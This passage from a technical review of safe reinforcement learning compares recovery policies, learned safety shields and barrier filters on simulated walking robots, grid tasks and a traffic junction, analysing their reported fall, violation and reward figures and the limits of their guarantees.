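Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as the estimated risk grows. The last factor is the dot product of the two proposed actions, which is positive if they point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. For example, if the task policy proposes one unit forward and the recovery policy one unit back, the dot product is −1. The task policy therefore loses reward for opposing the recovery policy near an obstacle, but the bonus has little effect elsewhere because $f$ is close to 0.

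This bonus rewards agreement even where the recovery policy is wrong. *SafeExplorer* instead trains the task policy to imitate actions only from recoveries that ended back in the safe region rather than in a fall.

*SafeExplorer* also changes how PPO estimates the value of states outside the safe region. It treats a recovery as one long step that earns no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step recovery that leads to a state worth 100 is worth $0.99^{20}\times100\approx82$, while a 159-step recovery to the same state is worth about 20. Training therefore discourages the task policy from actions that lead to long recoveries, even without a separate penalty.

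The safe region grows during training. At first it covers little more than the upright pose, so the recovery policy takes over at the slightest lean. As the region expands, the task policy keeps control in more states.

### Three simulated walking robots

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking robots, with ten seeds each. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial robot dog. A fall counts as a violation. None of the robots handles objects, but they measured how often recovery failed and how much training the recovery controller needed, two figures missing from the manipulation studies above.

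| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training falls, standard PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Training falls, *SafeExplorer* | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction | 255× | 43× | 21× |
| Training steps under recovery | 7.8% | 27.6% | about 12.9% |
| Average length of a recovery, in steps | 4.9 | 159 | about 20 |
| Interventions that ended in a fall | 0.21% | 8.72% | at most 2.96% |
| Falls while training the recovery controller | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
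| Reduction with those falls included | 21.3× | 2.0× | 2.8× |

The final reward matched PPO's on HalfCheetah and was higher on the other two robots. On Ant, it was 2,698 compared with PPO's 259. Go1 still fell 830 times during training, which is too many for most real robots. Its training corresponds to about 44 hours of walking, so it fell roughly once every three minutes.

Two constrained methods without a recovery policy provide a comparison for these reductions. On HalfCheetah, they averaged 17 and 9 falls, about as few as *SafeExplorer*, but earned over a quarter less reward. On Ant, one of them, constrained policy optimization, had 838 falls without a recovery controller, but earned less than half of *SafeExplorer*'s reward. On Go1, the most complex of the three robots, both had far more falls than *SafeExplorer*, so the advantage of recovery was clearest there.

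Removing parts of the method showed that most of the benefit came from imitation rather than the mask. The table gives final reward, then falls during training. Results are from ten seeds, except those for the mask alone, which are from five.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery steps left in the update | 4,884 / 165 | 1,364 / 4,505 | 6,004 / 2,844 |
| Mask alone | 1,982 / 306 | 222 / 50,011 | 4,374 / 972 |
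| Mask and imitation | 4,278 / 72 | 2,866 / 662 | 5,049 / 626 |
| Full *SafeExplorer* | 3,855 / 15 | 2,698 / 866 | 5,509 / 830 |

On Ant, the mask alone produced more falls than standard PPO, and about as many as PPO with Recovery RL's relabelling (51,987). This suggests that bias from relabelling was not the main problem there. But when imitation was used without the mask, training collapsed, with over 100,000 falls on Go1, because the recovery actions were so unlikely under the task policy that the updates became very large.

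The experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from imitating recoveries and how much from leaving out the failed ones, because no version imitated every recovery. A softer rule, which weighted recoveries by how much they improved the estimated value of the state, did much worse on Ant, with 11,745 falls.

Growing the safe region mattered most on HalfCheetah and Ant. Ant fell four times during training when the region was fixed at a quarter of its final radius, but its reward was 990, about the bonus for staying upright for a full episode. It fell 25,700 times when the region was fixed at its final radius. But on Go1, a region fixed at half the final radius gave nearly the same reward as the growing one, with fewer than half the falls.

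### How often recovery failed

Daneshmand and colleagues measured recovery directly by recording every state in which the recovery policy took over during a training run, then restarting the simulation from those states. On Ant, 91.3% of 16,366 interventions brought the robot back without a fall. The recovery rate was 97.0% on Go1 and 99.8% on HalfCheetah.

Each figure comes from a single run, and two of them differ widely from the main results. At a 0.21% failure rate, HalfCheetah's 80,546 interventions would have led to about 170 falls, but the main experiment averaged 15. The same calculation gives about 2,800 falls for Go1, compared with 830 in the main experiment. For Ant it gives about 1,430, compared with 866, which is within the normal variation between runs. The percentages are therefore more useful for ranking the three recovery policies than as precise failure rates.

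The recovery rate also depends on the task policy. Without imitation, the same Ant recovery policy succeeded in only 70.4% of 35,150 interventions. Imitation more than halved the number of interventions and let the remaining ones start from easier positions. A recovery rate measured on one system may therefore not hold for another with the same recovery policy.

### Testing the recovery controller first

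A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. Daneshmand and colleagues showed this with a fourth simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D, and proposed a quick test to run before any task training. They let an unprotected walker move around and saved 200 states, each at the moment it crossed the planned takeover threshold. With no intervention, the walker fell within about 15 to 20 steps from 88–97% of these states. The test measures a candidate recovery policy's catch rate, which is the share of these states from which it brings the walker back to the safe region.

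This is a stricter measure than the recovery rate across all interventions, because few of the starting states are false alarms. The result strongly predicted what happened in training:

| Recovery policy | Training falls | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% catch rate | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% catch rate | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% catch rate | 115,608 | 30 |

The best recovery policy cut falls by about three quarters but also reduced reward by 25%. The other two tripled the number of falls and left the task policy with almost no reward. A recovery policy may need a minimum catch rate to be useful, somewhere between 72% and 97%, but three recovery policies on one robot are too few to determine that minimum or show that it applies to other robots.

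A high catch rate also doesn't help if the switch doesn't activate. With an earlier definition of the safe region, the policy that caught 97% of falls reduced their number by only 7–13%, because the region had grown so large that a walker could collapse without leaving it. A second test is therefore needed alongside the catch rate to measure how many falls the switch detects in time.

Training the recovery controller also causes falls and takes robot time, as the last two rows of the first table show. On Ant, it caused 17,723 falls, so using *SafeExplorer* for a single training run only halves the total number of falls. Sharing the controller among 40 runs, as this study did, raises the reduction to 29×. Training the controller also took 28 to 69 hours of simulated robot time, with the robot starting from randomly tilted and twisted positions. Daneshmand and colleagues suggest using a simulator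 or a controlled rig for this stage. A robot arm could avoid some of this training with a scripted retreat or human demonstrations, but they didn't test either.

### Switching the recovery policy off

If another controller always protects a task policy during training, the task policy may never learn to succeed without it. In the opening example, proposing "right" succeeds only while the recovery policy keeps moving the arm left.

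Whether these takeovers are a problem depends on what the robot will run after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training inside a safety filter does not reduce long-run performance if the same filter stays on at deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the filter on, so a policy that has learned to avoid unnecessary corrections is corrected in the same way after training. But the 2025 proof assumes a filter that never lets the system leave its safe states. Ant's recovery policy falls well short of that, and on real hardware a sensor fault could disable a recovery policy altogether.

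The evidence is mixed on whether task policies come to depend on the recovery policy. Wang and colleagues found that training with a recovery policy made the task policy safer even when the recovery policy was switched off for testing. Over ten runs, the average cost was 15.8 for a policy trained without protection and 8.0 for one trained with the recovery policy. Adding the bonus for agreement lowered it to 4.3 or 5.8, depending on the bonus's form. Rewards differed by less than 10%.

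Daneshmand and colleagues found that reward was almost the same with and without the recovery policy on HalfCheetah and Ant, where the recovery policy had stopped intervening by the end of training. On Go1, the recovery policy was still in control for about 5% of steps. Switching it off lowered the reward by 11%, and the robot fell in about 40% of ten-second episodes. They therefore treat the recovery policy as a permanent part of the system.

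The task policy depended most on the recovery policy in Walker2D. With three sizes of safe region, the recovery policy controlled 27%, 20% and 11% of steps late in training, and switching it off cut the reward by 59%, 38% and 8%, respectively. In the first case, which had the fewest falls during training, the task policy alone earned a reward of 260, less than a third of what standard PPO earned after training without a recovery policy.

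## Proving that a way back exists

A recovery rate describes past interventions, so it can't prove that a robot will get back to safety from its current state. To prove that, an engineer needs an invariant set, which is a set of safe states in which some controller can keep the system forever. The engineer also has to show that the system can reach this set from its current state without a safety violation.

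The controller that does both jobs is called a backup controller. It is a recovery policy, but it is often a short formula instead of a neural network, because a simple controller is easier to analyse. For the car heading towards a wall, the backup controller applies full braking. The invariant set is every state in which the car is stopped with the brakes on, provided nothing else moves.

### ε-recoverable states

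Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, turn this idea into a test that a program can run before every action. The task policy takes one action, and the backup controller takes over from there. The starting state is recoverable if the system enters the invariant set within $N$ steps and no violation occurs during those steps. $N$ is the horizon. Since noise makes the outcome uncertain, the test tolerates a small probability of failure. A state is ε-recoverable if

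$$\Pr\big(\text{no violation in } N \text{ steps, and arrival in the invariant set}\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

This is stricter than asking whether any controller could save the system, because it checks only whether one backup controller could do so after the task policy's proposed action.

The horizon limits what the test can approve. Braking at 8 m/s² with ten decisions per second reduces the car's speed by 0.8 m/s at each decision, so stopping from 20 m/s takes 25 decisions. The task policy's own action adds one more, so the horizon must be at least $N=26$. With $N=20$, only 19 decisions remain for braking, enough to stop from 15.2 m/s, and the test would reject any higher speed, even on an empty road. A shorter horizon makes the system more cautious but not less safe, and a longer one takes more computing time.

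### Simulating the backup before each action

The method that Goodall and Belardinelli published in February 2026 uses Gaussian processes to run this test. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value along with a margin of error, and the margin widens where data is sparse. The method has four steps:

1. **Learn the dynamics.** One Gaussian process for each state variable learns how that variable changes after a given state and action. The data comes from the robot's own experience, starting with some random actions.
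2. **Simulate the backup.** From the current state, the models predict where the system would be after each of the next $N$ steps. Each prediction is an ellipsoid, a region that should contain the true state with high probability. It covers both random noise and gaps in the data.
3. **Check the ellipsoids.** All of them must lie inside the safe region, and the last must lie inside the invariant set.
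4. **Allow or replace.** If the check succeeds, the robot executes the task policy's action. Otherwise it executes the backup controller's.

The task policy trains on short simulated runs inside the learned models. The shield is off during these runs, so the policy never learns from a step on which another controller acted, which avoids having to decide which action to credit. If a simulated violation occurs, the run ends and the policy loses the remaining reward.

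Calculating the ellipsoids directly takes much less computation than simulating many random futures. To confirm by sampling, with 99% confidence, that a risk is below 1 in 10,000, the robot would need to simulate about 46,000 recoveries per decision, and all of them would have to succeed. But even the direct calculation took 1.7 seconds in a runtime test with a 20-step horizon and only four state variables, while an arm that decides ten times a second has only 0.1 seconds per decision.

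The method also needs prior knowledge to build its backup controllers, even though it learns models. In the experiments, these controllers came from simplified versions of the simulator's own equations. On real hardware, someone would need a reasonable model of the robot before learning began.

### Perfect safety, sometimes by standing still

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The table gives the reward and the share of safe episodes at the end of training for seven of the tasks. Its second column gives the theorem's guaranteed minimum. The comparison methods are constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO with an adjustable penalty, neither of which has a backup controller.

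| Task | Guaranteed | Shield | CPO | PPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 98% | 200 / 100% | 200 / 100% | 188 / 91% |
| Same cart, rewarded for moving | 98% | 31 / 100% | 152 / 98% | 171 / 81% |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 90% | 91 / 100% | −30 / 99.5% | 73 / 88% |
| Steer around one obstacle | 98% | 23 / 100% | 15 / 94% | 34 / 0% |
| Steer around two obstacles | 98% | 16 / 100% | 9 / 92% | 33 / 0% |
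| Reach a goal under a speed limit | 99% | 23 / 100% | 23 / 97% | 23 / 0% |
| One-legged hopping robot | 90% | 1,000 / 100% | 1,005 / 98% | 624 / 0% |

The shield had no violations at the end of training on any of the ten tasks. On seven, it earned the highest reward, or tied for the highest, among the methods with no violations. Two of those other methods were older shields that used the exact dynamics and ran without noise.

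The second row shows how much this safety can reduce reward. The shield earned a fifth of CPO's reward, and CPO was unsafe in only 2% of episodes, exactly the rate that the shield's guarantee would permit. The figures exclude early training, when the models were still inaccurate and the shielded system violated its constraints, so they aren't comparable with the violation counts for Recovery RL or *SEVI*, which cover all of training.

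The hopping robot is the most complex of the systems, with 11 state variables, and its perfect score is misleading. The invariant set was so small that almost no action passed the check, so the shield overrode the task policy at every step. The robot stood still for 1,000 steps and collected one point for each.

No one proved that this set was invariant, either. Goodall and Belardinelli tested each candidate size with 256 simulated runs. If all 256 succeed, that rules out failure rates above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, which is far weaker than the shield's limit of 1 in 10,000 for each action.

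### Whose mistakes the critic counts

If nobody can supply a backup controller, the system has to learn one, along with an estimate of where it works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; not the *SafeRL-Kit* group) took an early step in this direction by keeping Recovery RL's layout but changing what the safety critic estimates.

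Recovery RL's critic evaluates the composite policy, so a poor task policy makes many states appear dangerous. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a learner driver who has left the road several times on narrow lanes and decides never to use them again. The learner could keep practising there if an expert were ready to take the wheel.

The critic in the dead-ends method estimates the risk if the recovery policy takes over immediately after the action. Suppose the risk threshold is 10%, and turning into a narrow lane has a 15% chance of causing an accident under the composite policy but only a 1% chance under the recovery policy. Recovery RL blocks the turn, while the dead-ends method allows it.

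Zhang and colleagues describe Recovery RL's critic as evaluating the task policy rather than the composite policy, but their argument holds in either case. The best possible recovery policy is at least as safe as any other policy, so an exact critic for it allows every action that an exact critic for the task or composite policy would allow at the same threshold.

They also prove that such a critic can identify every dead end in a deterministic environment. The best recovery policy's discounted risk is 0 in every state that isn't a dead end. If every dead end leads to a violation within $H$ steps, the risk there is at least $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{H-1}$, so a threshold between the two values separates dead ends from other states. Randomness removes this gap, because even a good state then carries some risk.

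To measure conservatism, Zhang and colleagues added each pretrained switch and recovery policy to the same task policies, which had finished training without protection. The simulated robots had to reach goals without entering hazards. Each cell covers 500 episodes and gives the reward, the share of episodes with a violation, and the share of steps that the recovery policy controlled.

| Robot | No recovery | Recovery RL | Dead-ends method |
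|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 12.6 / 75% / 0% | 5.5 / 12% / 55% | 10.6 / 0% / 28% |
| Car | 16.7 / 73% / 0% | 0.1 / 3% / 61% | 8.2 / 3% / 33% |
| Four-legged | 17.0 / 91% / 0% | 0.8 / 0% / 99% | 13.3 / 0.2% / 78% |

With the car, both methods reduced violations to about 3% of episodes, but the car earned almost no reward under Recovery RL. The change of critic explains only part of this difference. The dead-ends method also used a different algorithm for learning from recorded data, and giving Recovery RL a similar algorithm made it noticeably less cautious. Both methods depended on two million recorded steps, half of them from training an unprotected robot, so collecting such data with a real car would have meant many crashes.

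### Rules about sequences of events

In another paper, *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli develop the same idea into a theory with guarantees. The theory also covers rules that depend on the order of events, such as "after picking up a diver, return to the surface within 30 steps". A submarine's current position isn't enough to tell whether it is obeying this rule, because that also depends on when it picked up the diver.

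*RECREG* tracks the rule with an automaton, a small machine that moves between a fixed number of memory states as events happen. For the diver rule, these states mainly record the number of steps since the pickup, and one means that time has run out. The system adds the memory state to the ordinary state, so breaking the rule becomes the same as entering a forbidden state. This makes the problem larger. In one grid world with 225 cells, a rule with a ten-step deadline needs 22 memory states, which makes 4,950 combined states.

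In *RECREG*, the recovery policy learns to minimise the probability of ever entering a forbidden state. Unlike Recovery RL, *RECREG* applies no discount before a violation, so a violation that is certain to happen counts fully however far away it is. Once the recovery policy is as safe as possible, the shield allows every action whose risk under that policy is below the limit.

Goodall and Belardinelli also replace Recovery RL's relabelling. They argue that if an inaccurate shield lets some dangerous actions through early on, the task policy may learn that these actions earn high rewards and keep proposing them. *RECREG* sets the value of every rejected action to 0. Their proof requires that rewards are never negative, so that 0 is the worst possible value. One of their test tasks breaks this requirement by penalising an action by 1 point, so a rejected action can be valued more highly than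 a permitted one.

*RECREG* has three versions. The first is given the exact transition probabilities, the second estimates them by counting observed transitions, and the third is model-free and learns the risk directly. Each cell below gives the reward, then the share of safe episodes, over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Required | Known probabilities | Counted | Model-free | CPO |
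|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a data buffer from emptying | 96% | −21.4 / 95.1% | −22.9 / 98.5% | −21.7 / 96.1% | −23.2 / 95.7% |
| Cross a slippery bridge | 95% | 1.00 / 100% | 1.00 / 99.8% | 1.00 / 99.8% | 0.00 / 98.2% |
| Grid with a ten-step deadline | 99% | 26.3 / 99.7% | 23.2 / 99.6% | 26.5 / 97.9% | 11.3 / 97.4% |
| Small Pacman game | 99% | 0.995 / 99.7% | 0.06 / 98.4% | 0.91 / 89.4% | 0.49 / 97.3% |

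In Pacman, a shield that was given the probabilities kept the agent safe and let it collect nearly all the reward. Of the two versions that weren't given them, one let the agent collect almost no reward and the other allowed a violation in more than a tenth of episodes.

The model-free version met the required level on five of the nine test tasks. Three of its four misses were on the rules for the large grid world, for which the paper gives two different requirements, 99% in the results and 97.5% in the task description. At 97.5%, the model-free version would meet all three. The numerical results omit Recovery RL, so they don't show how much conservatism the new design removed.

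For tasks that use camera images, *RECREG* uses a neural world model and no longer provides the strict guarantee. On a simulated car, this reduced the violation rate from 8.4% to 0.4% and the reward by 57%. An older shield built on the same world model did about equally well.

### How small risks add up

Both theorems limit the risk of a whole episode by adding the risks that the shield accepts at each step:

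$$\Pr(\text{a violation within } T \text{ steps})\le \varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_T.$$

If the shield allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 at each step, the total risk is at most 2% over 200 steps and 10% over 1,000. These limits match the guarantees of 98% and 90% in the Gaussian process results. (The caption for those results gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, but most of the listed guarantees fit 1 in 10,000, which is also the default setting.) Adding the risks gives an upper limit even if they are related. If they were independent, the total risk over 1,000 steps would be 9.5%.

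A robot that makes ten decisions a second completes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. In an hour it takes 36,000 steps, for which the sum is 3.6. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the theorem then gives no useful limit on the risk. Keeping the risk below 1% per hour would require a limit of about 1 in 3.6 million per step.

A step adds to the total risk only if the shield approves the task policy's action. The risk of an approved action already includes the risk of any recovery that might follow, so a robot that constantly hands control to the recovery policy can have a very low calculated risk.

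The limits can differ between steps. A shrinking series, $\varepsilon_t = 6\varepsilon/\big(\pi^2(t+1)^2\big)$, adds up to $\varepsilon$ over infinitely many steps. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it allows a risk of 0.6% on the first step but only 0.00006% on the hundredth, even if the robot's surroundings are no more dangerous. *RECREG* instead keeps a running budget and subtracts only the risk of a violation on the next step, because subtracting the whole future risk each time would count the same distant hazard repeatedly. Its image-based experiments used a fixed limit of 1% per step. Over a 1,000-step episode, those limits add up to 10, which is above 1, so no guarantee remains.

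The proofs also leave out some risk. The theorem in *RECREG* allows the starting state a risk of up to $\varepsilon$ under the recovery policy. If that policy has to act first, its risk is added to the budget, and the total could approach $2\varepsilon$. The theorem for the Gaussian process shield avoids this by requiring a start inside the invariant set, but its proof treats each predicted state separately. If each of 20 predictions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be up to 0.2%. In the worst case, this raises the bound for a 200-step episode from 2% to 40%.

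The ellipsoids may also be too small. Their width of 3.82 standard deviations covers 99.99% of a normal distribution in one dimension, but only about 99.4% in four. The 99.99% figure is right for a single limit, such as the largest permitted angle of a pole, but not for staying inside a region with many sides. The shield had no violations at the end of training, so the real risk on these simple tasks was probably much lower than the worst case.

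### Contact and traffic

A known safe start is the easiest assumption to satisfy, for example with a parked car or an arm that has pulled back from the table. This is harder in the middle of a task. An arm that freezes while pressing a plug against a socket keeps pressing, so the invariant set must limit force as well as position.

Contact also breaks the assumption that the system changes smoothly. A plug that touches the rim of a socket might stick where it is or slip 5 mm sideways. The Gaussian process shield replaces these two outcomes with a single bell curve centred at 2.5 mm, where the plug never ends up. In the experiments, some predictions failed a normality test even without contact, though the test was sensitive enough to detect harmless deviations. The guarantee also assumes that the error margins are wide enough to cover the actual errors. A slippery patch like the one in Cao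 and Bansal's driving test would violate that assumption without widening the margins.

The theoretical guarantee for the counted version of *RECREG* applies only after the system has tried every action in every state a number of times that grows with $(H/\varepsilon')^2$ and with the number of states, where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead and $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted error. For the data buffer, which has only 20 states, the paper's settings imply billions of trials of each action in each state. The good results in the table therefore came long before the guarantee took effect.

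Both methods also handle much smaller problems than manipulation. Goodall and Belardinelli expect Gaussian processes to require a lot of computation above about 20 state variables. A seven-joint arm has 14, an angle and a speed for each joint, and one loose object adds 12 for its position, orientation and motion. *RECREG*'s tables are even more limited. The largest covers 8,124 game states, whereas dividing each of the arm's 14 variables into ten levels would give 100 trillion states.

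In traffic, other road users can make a resting place unsafe. A car that has stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not in an invariant set unless the drivers behind it can stop too. The engineer therefore has to assume how those drivers behave, and the proof guarantees safety only if that assumption holds. The Gaussian process shield can handle moving obstacles if their motion is known, but learning that motion remains an open problem.

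*RECREG* can treat another agent as part of the transition probabilities, as it does with the ghost in Pacman. Both learned versions missed the 99% requirement even though the ghost follows one fixed rule, partly chasing and partly moving at random. Human drivers also react to what the car does, so the probabilities a shield learned from a cautious car may be wrong once the task policy drives more boldly.

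## Recovery policies compared with other safety methods in simulated traffic

A robot arm can usually recover by pulling back and waiting, because the objects around it stay still. This is harder for a car in a junction, where other traffic keeps moving. Suppose a car is turning left at 8 m/s when its recovery policy brakes at 5 m/s². It stops after 6.4 m, perhaps across the oncoming lane. An oncoming driver at 10 m/s who takes a second to react and then brakes at the same rate needs 20 m to stop. If that driver is only 15 m away, the recovery policy has caused a collision that the car might have avoided by continuing.

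A recovery policy for traffic also has to weigh dangers against each other, such as hitting the car in front and being hit from behind. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) found that this balance can be delicate when they ran Recovery RL on a simulated four-legged robot that could collapse or collide with obstacles. When they put a high weight on avoiding collapse, the recovery policy ignored obstacles and collisions surged, but with a low weight the robot tended to collapse in front of the obstacles.

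Simulators differ in how other drivers react to the car. In some, other drivers give way when they predict a collision, which can prevent a crash that the car's bad decision would have caused. Others replay recorded traffic, so a car that brakes where the original driver did not may be hit from behind by a vehicle that would have slowed down in reality. Collision rates from the two kinds of simulator are therefore not comparable.

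### A junction without traffic lights

Li, Yu and colleagues (not the group behind FARL) published the most useful current comparison in September 2026, in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*. Their own method, RUDC, combines cautious learning with a filter that corrects individual actions, and has no recovery policy.

The learning part uses five critics that separately predict a range of possible returns for each action. It trains the policy to maximise the average of the worst quarter of these returns. The critics' disagreement, combined with the spread of the bad outcomes, gives a measure of uncertainty.

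The filter is a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the car may use up its safety margin. For each nearby vehicle, the margin is $h=d^2-d_{\min}^2$, where $d$ is the distance and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed. In one version, $h$ may shrink by at most about 10% per decision. If $d_{\min}$ is 5 m and the vehicles are 10 m apart, $h$ is 75 and must be at least 67.5 at the next decision, 0.1 s later, so the vehicles may approach each other at no more than 3.8 m/s. At 6 m apart, the limit is about 0.9 m/s.

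With a fixed rule like this, an oncoming car can exceed the limit by itself. RUDC therefore relaxes the rule when uncertainty is below its 95th percentile and tightens it above that. But the relaxed rule lets $h$ fall below zero, so in most situations it no longer guarantees the minimum distance. RUDC also uses a small network to correct for errors in the filter's model of motion.

The test uses a simulated four-lane junction without traffic lights, where the other drivers predict two seconds ahead and yield according to right of way. In the easier task, the car turns left, turns right or goes straight on in ordinary traffic. In the harder one, it turns left across traffic that is 50% denser.

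The baselines include Recovery RL, a safety layer and a Lagrangian method with one adjustable penalty, all described earlier. Feasible actor-critic (FAC) learns a different penalty for each state, so that a safe stretch of road cannot make up for a dangerous one. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm without a separate safety constraint, and DSAC is a version of SAC that predicts a range of returns.

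The remaining baseline, the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), comes from Zhang and colleagues, the group behind SafeRL-Kit. It trains a policy with a fixed penalty for actions whose predicted cost $Q_c$ exceeds a limit $\delta$. Before the car executes an action, USL adjusts it in up to 20 small steps, stopping when the predicted cost is within the limit:

$$a^{k+1}=a^k-\frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\nabla_{a}\big[Q_c(s,a^k)-\delta\big]^+$$

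The gradient gives the direction in which the cost rises fastest, $Z_k$ rescales it, and $\eta$ sets the largest change per step. In the original experiments $\eta$ was 0.05, so 20 steps could reduce full acceleration to zero but not turn it into braking. USL needs both stages, the penalty and the adjustments. In a simulated task with a speed limit, 0.6% of steps were unsafe with both, 5% with the penalty alone and 39% with the adjustments alone.

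Each cell below gives the result in ordinary traffic, then in the dense left turn. A frozen drive is one that runs out of time, and violations include collisions and leaving the road.

| Method | Success, % | Frozen, % | Violation, % | Speed, m/s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUDC, version T | 92.3 / 86.3 | 3.2 / 5.8 | 4.5 / 7.9 | 7.3 / 6.7 | 115 / 83 |
| RUDC, version E | 91.7 / 87.1 | 2.9 / 4.1 | 5.8 / 8.8 | 7.1 / 7.4 | 112 / 78 |
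| USL | 88.5 / 81.6 | 0.0 / 1.9 | 11.5 / 16.5 | 8.7 / 8.4 | 85 / 50 |
| DSAC | 80.8 / 71.3 | 4.6 / 7.1 | 14.6 / 21.6 | 8.3 / 7.7 | 82 / 31 |
| Safety layer | 77.3 / 63.3 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 22.5 / 36.1 | 8.9 / 8.4 | 48 / 11 |
| SAC | 75.4 / 61.3 | 3.5 / 3.3 | 21.1 / 35.3 | 8.5 / 8.7 | 61 / −52 |
| Lagrangian | 74.5 / 67.8 | 13.1 / 9.4 | 12.4 / 23.1 | 7.6 / 8.1 | 28 / 1 |
| FAC | 64.4 / 56.1 | 22.1 / 21.6 | 13.6 / 22.3 | 6.6 / 7.1 | 42 / 7 |
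| Recovery RL | 43.0 / 36.9 | 42.0 / 47.3 | 15.0 / 15.8 | 6.5 / 5.4 | 32 / −41 |

Recovery RL completed the fewest drives in both tasks and froze in nearly half of its drives. Its violation rate was seventh-lowest of nine in ordinary traffic and third-lowest in the dense left turn. Freezing can lower the violation rate, because a frozen drive has not yet faced all the danger of crossing. Among drives that ended in either success or a violation, Recovery RL had a violation in 26% in ordinary traffic, compared with 22% for SAC, which had no safety constraint. In the dense left turn, Recovery RL had a violation in 30% of such drives and SAC in 37%. Excluding the frozen drives is only a rough correction, since they may have been the harder ones, but it removes most of the apparent benefit of recovery.

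RUDC had the highest success rate and the lowest violation rate, but it was not the fastest. Removing its filter raised violations from 4.5% to 10.1% in ordinary traffic, but the car made more progress, freezing in only 0.1% of drives and travelling half a metre per second faster.

### Looking safe by standing still

Li and colleagues also tested the barrier filter without its uncertainty adjustment. In ordinary traffic, version T then had violations in 4.6% of drives, almost the same rate as the full method. But it completed only 9% of its drives because the car froze in 86% of them, so violation rates alone are not enough to compare the two.

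A car can lower its collision rate by standing still. The time limit may end the test before the car enters the dangerous part of the junction, and in some simulators the other traffic avoids stationary cars. The rate per drive also ignores distance. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes a policy that hardly moved and had 0.083 collisions per drive, and a faster one that had 0.293 per drive, or 2.71 per kilometre. If the slow policy covered 10 m per drive, its rate would be 8.3 per kilometre, about three times the faster policy's. The paper doesn't give the slow policy's distance, but reports that its collisions per kilometre were extremely high.

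A driving policy can avoid collisions by staying nearly still, and learning methods find this solution easily. In *DriveMind* (2025), policies that were penalised for collisions but received no graded reward for driving well barely moved, while the paper's own method averaged 19 km/h and completed 97% of its drives with an impact speed near zero. On one track in *ReBound* (2026), a planner had a lower collision rate than the learned driver because it stopped in front of walls.

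A recovery policy is especially prone to leaving the car stuck at a junction, because it gains nothing by setting off again once the car has stopped. If the estimated risk of crossing stays above the threshold, the switch keeps blocking the task policy's actions to move off until time runs out.

Average route completion can be high even when drives fail to reach the destination. In ordinary traffic, Recovery RL covered 91% of its route on average. If its successful drives covered the whole route, its unsuccessful ones covered an average of 85%.

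Slow driving doesn't guarantee safety. In the *V-Max* (2025) benchmark, which uses recorded traffic scenes, the driver that covered the smallest share of its route (79%) also had the highest collision rate (13%).

### The opposite failure in 2023

Zhang and colleagues (2023) sorted these methods into projection (correcting single actions), recovery and optimisation, and classed USL as a mixture of projection and optimisation. They tested all of them on six simulated tasks with the same settings and five training runs each. Two of the tasks allow a direct comparison between an arm pushing a cube past an obstacle and a car driving through traffic. Each cell gives the return, then the share of steps with a violation.

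| Method | Type | Arm | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| USL | Mixed | 0.96 / 0.2% | 0.73 / 0.9% |
| Recovery RL | Recovery | 0.89 / 0.7% | 0.78 / 2.8% |
| FAC | Optimisation | 0.92 / 3.5% | 0.69 / 0.7% |
| Lagrangian | Optimisation | 0.77 / 6.3% | 0.74 / 1.9% |
| Safety layer | Projection | 0.55 / 6.3% | 0.73 / 2.6% |
| No safety method | – | 0.16 / 12.6% | 0.80 / 3.8% |

Recovery RL was the second safest method with the arm, and it did the task far better than a learner without protection. With the car, it was the least safe of the five methods but made the most progress, much as in the group's SafeRL-Kit tests. During training it reduced the share of unsafe driving steps only from 6.2% to 5.4%. Zhang and colleagues again blame errors in the safety critic. Such errors would matter more in traffic, where risk depends on several moving vehicles instead of one cube.

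So the same algorithm drove too boldly in 2023 but froze in 2026. Part of the change probably comes from how each study defined cost, although the junction is also a different task. Zhang and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They avoided costs based on distance because these need adjusting for each task. Li and colleagues assigned a cost of 5 for a violation and added up to 1 whenever another vehicle or the road edge was too close. The added cost starts at a distance of 3, presumably in metres, and reaches its maximum at a distance of 1.

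The switch used a limit of 0.2, so a 4% chance of an immediate collision was enough to trigger it. A single step with a gap of 2 m has a cost of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect critic would trigger the switch up to 91 steps earlier, or about nine seconds at ten decisions per second. In an average drive, SAC came within 2.1 m of another vehicle, so an ordinary crossing could have put the recovery policy in control almost from the start.

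Li and colleagues attribute the freezing to Recovery RL's rigid threshold. Based on the arithmetic, the value they chose also appears far too strict for a system that takes full control when the threshold is crossed. USL used the same limit and almost never froze, probably because it only adjusts actions. The paper doesn't report how often the recovery policy was in control, which would show whether the threshold was too strict.

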